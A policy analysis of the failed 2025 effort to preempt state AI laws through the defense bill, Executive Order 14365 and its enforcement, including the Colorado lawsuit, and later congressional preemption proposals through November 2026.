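Bloomberg Government's *Republican Hardliners Back Advancing Defense Policy Bill* (2025) reported that Speaker Johnson was closely involved in choosing which provisions went into the bill. He and Thune could have tried to overrule the committees' negotiators, but that would have risked the Democratic support the bill needed in both chambers.

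### The search for a compromise

Republican leaders considered combining preemption with rules to protect children online, according to a Politico report cited in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*. Such a deal might have appealed to Hawley and Blackburn, and it would have let leaders answer the complaint that Congress was removing protections without replacing them. No text of the deal became public, and neither did any account of who rejected it or whether leaders ever made a firm offer.

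On December 2, while the White House was still looking for acceptable wording, Thune told the Washington Examiner that the measure was "controversial" and that "both sides are kind of dug in". The newspaper's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House* summed up the objections in Congress as a concern for states' rights and a general feeling that a national framework should come first. Some drafts reportedly contained a narrow set of federal standards, which might not have satisfied members who wanted a national framework first. Even a generous set would not have resolved the concern for states' rights.

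Negotiators returned to the idea in 2026, with Blackburn now leading the talks. In June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported her spokesperson as saying that the package would combine preemption with the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, age-verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Trump met Cruz, Blackburn and other Republican senators on July 20 without giving her proposal his final endorsement, IAPP reported. Blackburn's role confirms that she was open to preemption on the right terms. Negotiators still had no agreement after eight months, which suggests that those in November would have had trouble even with a later deadline.

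### The decision

Scalise announced on Tuesday, December 2, that Republicans would look for another place to put the provision. He said it would have been great to add it to the defense bill, but that bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit". The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal* also quotes him as saying "it's a bill that you have to build a separate coalition on".

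Scalise probably meant that the defense bill needs its own coalition, although "it" could also refer to the AI measure. Either way, he was saying that the two measures drew support from different groups of members. This fits the House numbers, because the defense bill needed votes from Democrats who opposed preemption. He did not say that the governors, attorneys general or advocacy groups had changed his mind.

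PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025) reported that he still wanted to prevent states "like California" from damaging innovation, as he believed Europe had done. Rogers told Politico that the provision "doesn't have enough support", a remark that Adams quoted the same day. Hawley responded to Scalise's announcement by calling the measure "a terrible provision" that "should remain OUT".

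The committees released the final text without the provision on the night of Sunday, December 7. They also left out both the ban on a central bank digital currency and the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to restrict exports of advanced chips, as the newsletter Franklin Square Tech Weekly noted. Trump signed the bill on December 18.

### Opposition or bad timing?

Opponents credited their coalition with defeating the block. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, wrote that the attempt had mobilized parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and workers. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* also credited a broad alliance, from child-safety groups to Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders. It blamed Scalise and Cruz for starting with a proposal to block state laws without a meaningful federal standard. The Washington Stand credited Republicans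 in Congress, but its article also wrongly reported that the Senate had passed the defense bill that week. None of the three articles cited a leader or negotiator saying that outside pressure had decided the matter.

The rival explanation is that the measure came too late and did not belong in a defense bill. On November 18, the day after Scalise made his plan public, Rogers said that only a "narrow set of issues" remained and that he expected to file the bill the following week (Bloomberg Government, *Top Republican Says Compromise Defense Policy Bill Out Next Week*, 2025). Mitchell's *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges* (2025) described the House and Senate as already in the "endgame". Leaders also had no agreed text to start from.

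But Rogers's schedule slipped. The bill came out on December 7, almost three weeks after he spoke, and negotiators were still discussing housing and other additions in late November. The final bill also included provisions unrelated to defense. It requires the FBI to disclose when it is investigating candidates for federal office, and it creates a system for screening American investment in Chinese technology. A late or unrelated provision could get in if enough people agreed to it. Rogers and Scalise complained about a lack of agreement, and neither cited the calendar in the remarks that reporters quoted. The deadline mattered mainly because it left little time to make a disputed proposal acceptable to enough members.

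Opposition inside Congress therefore explains more of the outcome than timing does. How much the outside campaign added is less clear. Schatz, Reed and Rogers had all objected by November 21, before the state legislators and attorneys general sent their letters, so those letters cannot have caused the first resistance. The summer campaign may have influenced it, since Markey and Warren cited that earlier coalition of governors, state officials and advocates when they asked Democrats to stay united. The November letters probably made it easier for Republicans in Congress to keep opposing a plan that Trump had endorsed, because more than a hundred of the signers were Republican state legislators. No published account names a member of Congress who changed position because of the letters.

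## The executive order that followed, and what it achieved

When Scalise gave up on the defense bill on December 2, the White House already had a substitute, the draft order of November 19, which ran to six pages according to Hendrix's *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025). The order would have tried to deter state regulation by threatening lawsuits and the loss of some federal funds, according to Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025). Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that Sacks would have been involved in most of the agency work and that the approach had "far less teeth than legislation".

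The White House held back the draft order while Congress worked on the defense bill. *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, described it as "apparently paused". This gave Republican leaders time to try for a statute, which would have been stronger than an order. After they failed, three people familiar with the matter told Axios that the order was "back in play". Joe Allen, an ally of Steve Bannon, warned that handing control of AI to technology companies and an ineffective Congress would be a disaster for Trump. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

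### What the order tells agencies to do

The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Until Congress passes one, the order directs federal agencies to act against state laws that conflict with that policy.

| Responsible official or agency | Task | Deadline |
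|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Set conditions on remaining BEAD broadband money | March 11, 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
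| Two White House advisers | Draft a proposal for Congress | None |

The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.

Much of the rest of the order depends on the Commerce Department's list of state laws. At a minimum, the list must include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. States with listed laws would lose access to BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left for purposes other than building broadband networks. The FCC's deadline is also counted from the day the list is published.

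The order extends the funding threat to other discretionary grants, though less firmly. Agencies must determine whether they may make these grants conditional on a state not passing a conflicting AI law or, if it already has one, signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

### What changed from the leaked draft

Transformer published the leaked draft, and *Rumored Trump EO* reproduces it in a machine transcription. The draft already contained the task force, the list, the funding conditions and the assignments to the two commissions, with the same deadlines as the final order. Most of the changes between the two were in tone and scope.

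The draft criticized California's "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" and blamed state AI laws on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The signed order dropped both passages but kept the draft's criticism of Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. It also narrowed the task force's targets from state AI laws in general to those inconsistent with the order's policy and added the word "onerous" to the BEAD condition.

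The most important addition to the draft was a list of exemptions. The advisers' proposal to Congress must not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers could exempt other subjects later.

These exemptions addressed some of the objections from November. Governors, attorneys general and parents had all stressed child safety, and DeSantis had also wanted states to keep control over data centers. But the exemptions did not cover rent-setting algorithms, discrimination in hiring, insurance denials or the catastrophic risks of advanced models, which had worried unions and other advocacy groups.

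The order's exemptions apply only to its proposal for Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That assurance may have mattered politically, but it is not in the order, so the administration could drop it without amending the text.

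### Why an order cannot do what a statute does

The president, unlike Congress, cannot override state law directly. An executive order directs federal agencies, which need authority from the Constitution or Congress for any action that affects the states. Companies therefore still had to obey every state AI law the day after Trump signed the order.

Four days after the signing, Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He had already called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). DeSantis also argued that only Congress could preempt state AI laws nationwide, according to the Washington Examiner's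 *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026).

The administration's interstate commerce argument is based on a real problem, that large states' AI laws affect people elsewhere, but many ordinary product laws do too. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farmers were outside California. A state AI law would be easier to challenge if it favored local companies over outsiders.

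It is also difficult to argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, because Congress has passed few rules on AI that a state law could conflict with. Claims based on free speech or equal protection do not need a federal AI statute. For example, a state that compels a company to publish opinions may violate the First Amendment. But such claims apply only to particular requirements, so even if the federal government won, the state's other AI laws would remain in place.

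Funding conditions could work faster, since a legislature might drop a bill rather than risk losing money. The federal government often attaches conditions to grants, and the order cites provisions of the broadband statute as authority for its BEAD condition. However, an agency cannot impose conditions that Congress did not authorize, and the Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending.

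The White House apparently anticipated this problem, since the order requires the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the AI applications that need fast networks. The connection might be plausible for some laws, but a rule on hiring algorithms seems unlikely to interfere with laying cable. Opponents could also point out that the Senate had already rejected a moratorium tied to BEAD money.

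A valid FCC regulation can preempt state law, but Congress created the commission to regulate communications and has not clearly given it power over AI models. The order asks the FCC only to consider adopting a standard.

The FTC's approach relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The argument is that if a state required a developer to make a model's truthful answers false, the developer would have to deceive its customers, so federal law would override the requirement. This might work against a law that did require false answers, but it is much weaker against one that requires a company to check whether its hiring software disadvantages women, because the company could change how the software ranks applicants without deceiving anyone. A policy statement would also only set out the commission's view, which a court could reject.

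### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

The administration first went to court against Colorado. The Justice Department had set up its task force in January, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Challenge to Colorado AI Law* (2026). On April 9 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the state's 2024 AI Act, and on April 24 the department asked to join the case. It was the first time the department had intervened in a challenge to a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

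In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the law's duty to prevent discrimination violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department said the law would require companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex, yet exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The order had put two other arguments first, one about interstate commerce and one about preemption. The announcement quoted officials from the civil rights and civil divisions but did not mention the new task force, so it is unclear how much the task force contributed.

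xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, soon agreed to ask the court to pause the case because state legislators might replace the law before their session ended in mid-May, StateScoop reported. On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended the deadlines without deciding whether the law was constitutional. Colorado would not enforce the law, which was due to take effect on June 30, until the court had ruled on a motion that xAI had yet to file, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

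Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's AI law on May 14. It relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. This is the closest the administration came to a victory, since it got a weaker law without having to win in court. But Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, before Trump signed the order, and xAI had sued before the federal government joined the case. The federal intervention probably added pressure for changes the state was already considering.

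### Missed deadlines and new state laws

The other parts of the order moved slowly. The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, but the department had still not published it in the spring, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Without the list, the BEAD condition had no identified states to apply to, and the countdown to the FCC's deadline could not start.

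ABC News reported on June 14 that the White House had given no indication of withholding money from any state. It also reported no sign that the administration had gone to court over a state's AI law, but this overlooked the administration's intervention in Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year's federal actions mentioned no state that had lost funds and treated a court ruling on the administration's theories as still to come.

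The FTC missed its deadline by almost four months. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Governor Polis had signed the replacement for that law about seven weeks before the vote. EPIC told the commission on July 31 that it had no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

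States kept legislating on AI. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data privacy, told the Associated Press in June that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. A growing number of states were restricting how chatbots interact with people, especially children. Illinois legislators passed a bill, almost unanimously, that would require developers of large advanced models to prepare for catastrophic risks and have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own policies. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, responded to Trump's threat by saying that Illinois is "pretty independent." The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in mid-June.

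ABC News found that state legislators had moved from broad regulation to narrower bills. It attributed the change to governors vetoing or otherwise stopping earlier efforts as too hard on the industry. Some of those defeats came before the order, so the order cannot be the whole reason for the shift.

The White House had more success in Florida, where DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights failed. The state's House of Representatives sided with the White House and declined to hear the bill, according to the Washington Examiner. The bill included protections for children, a subject the order told Trump's advisers to leave to the states. Republican legislators therefore seem more likely to have deferred to the president, or to have had their own doubts about the bill, than to have responded to any legal threat.

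DeSantis did not change his position. After reports in June of new talks on federal preemption, he wrote that overriding the states without a "sensible federal framework" was "just an amnesty for Big Tech". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also filed a complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had knowingly put profits ahead of consumer safety.

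### Congress tries again

The White House responded to the order's request for legislation with a framework on March 20, 2026. It urged Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability, shield developers from lawsuits and avoid creating a new regulatory agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). It also called for protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC dismissed the framework as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

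On June 4, two House members released a more detailed proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They were Jay Obernolte, who had defended the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had attacked Republican leaders over preemption in November. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

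Unlike the House's 2025 moratorium, the draft replaced some of the state laws it blocked with substantial federal rules. It required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

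Many of the earlier opponents still objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's state, and its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the draft "a disastrous proposal" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026).

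State legislators sent another letter, and 51 of its signers had also signed the June 2025 letter against the original moratorium, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. The legislators wrote that the draft would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. This was wrong about catastrophic risk, for which the draft had detailed rules, but fairer about the other laws they mentioned, such as those on training models with copyrighted works or preventing discrimination against workers and homebuyers.

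Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written".

The sponsors then narrowed the preemption and introduced a revised bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. These changes won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, according to Capitol Releases.

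Blackburn's talks with the White House were proving difficult. Advocates for children's online safety were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, and White House officials disagreed over how many state laws to override, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that her office had promised the package would not include "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". The 2025 coalition had partly split. Blackburn and Trahan were now writing preemption proposals, while DeSantis, the state legislators and several advocacy groups still opposed the versions they had seen.

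In September, Thune and Cruz were discussing another bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, would let the government block the release of unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. As in November 2025, the negotiators had published no text. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

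The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 was another possible route to preemption. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Axios reported that the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Dick Durbin, had tried to add measures on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. It is not clear whether anyone tried to add preemption.

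On November 19, 2026, with Democrats due to take control of the House in January, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to what she called "floor preemption". The bill would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protected people more than it did. This is close to the federal floor that Bonta had asked for a year earlier and has the same drawback for companies. The change could win back some of the bill's critics, but courts might have to decide which state laws count as "more protective".
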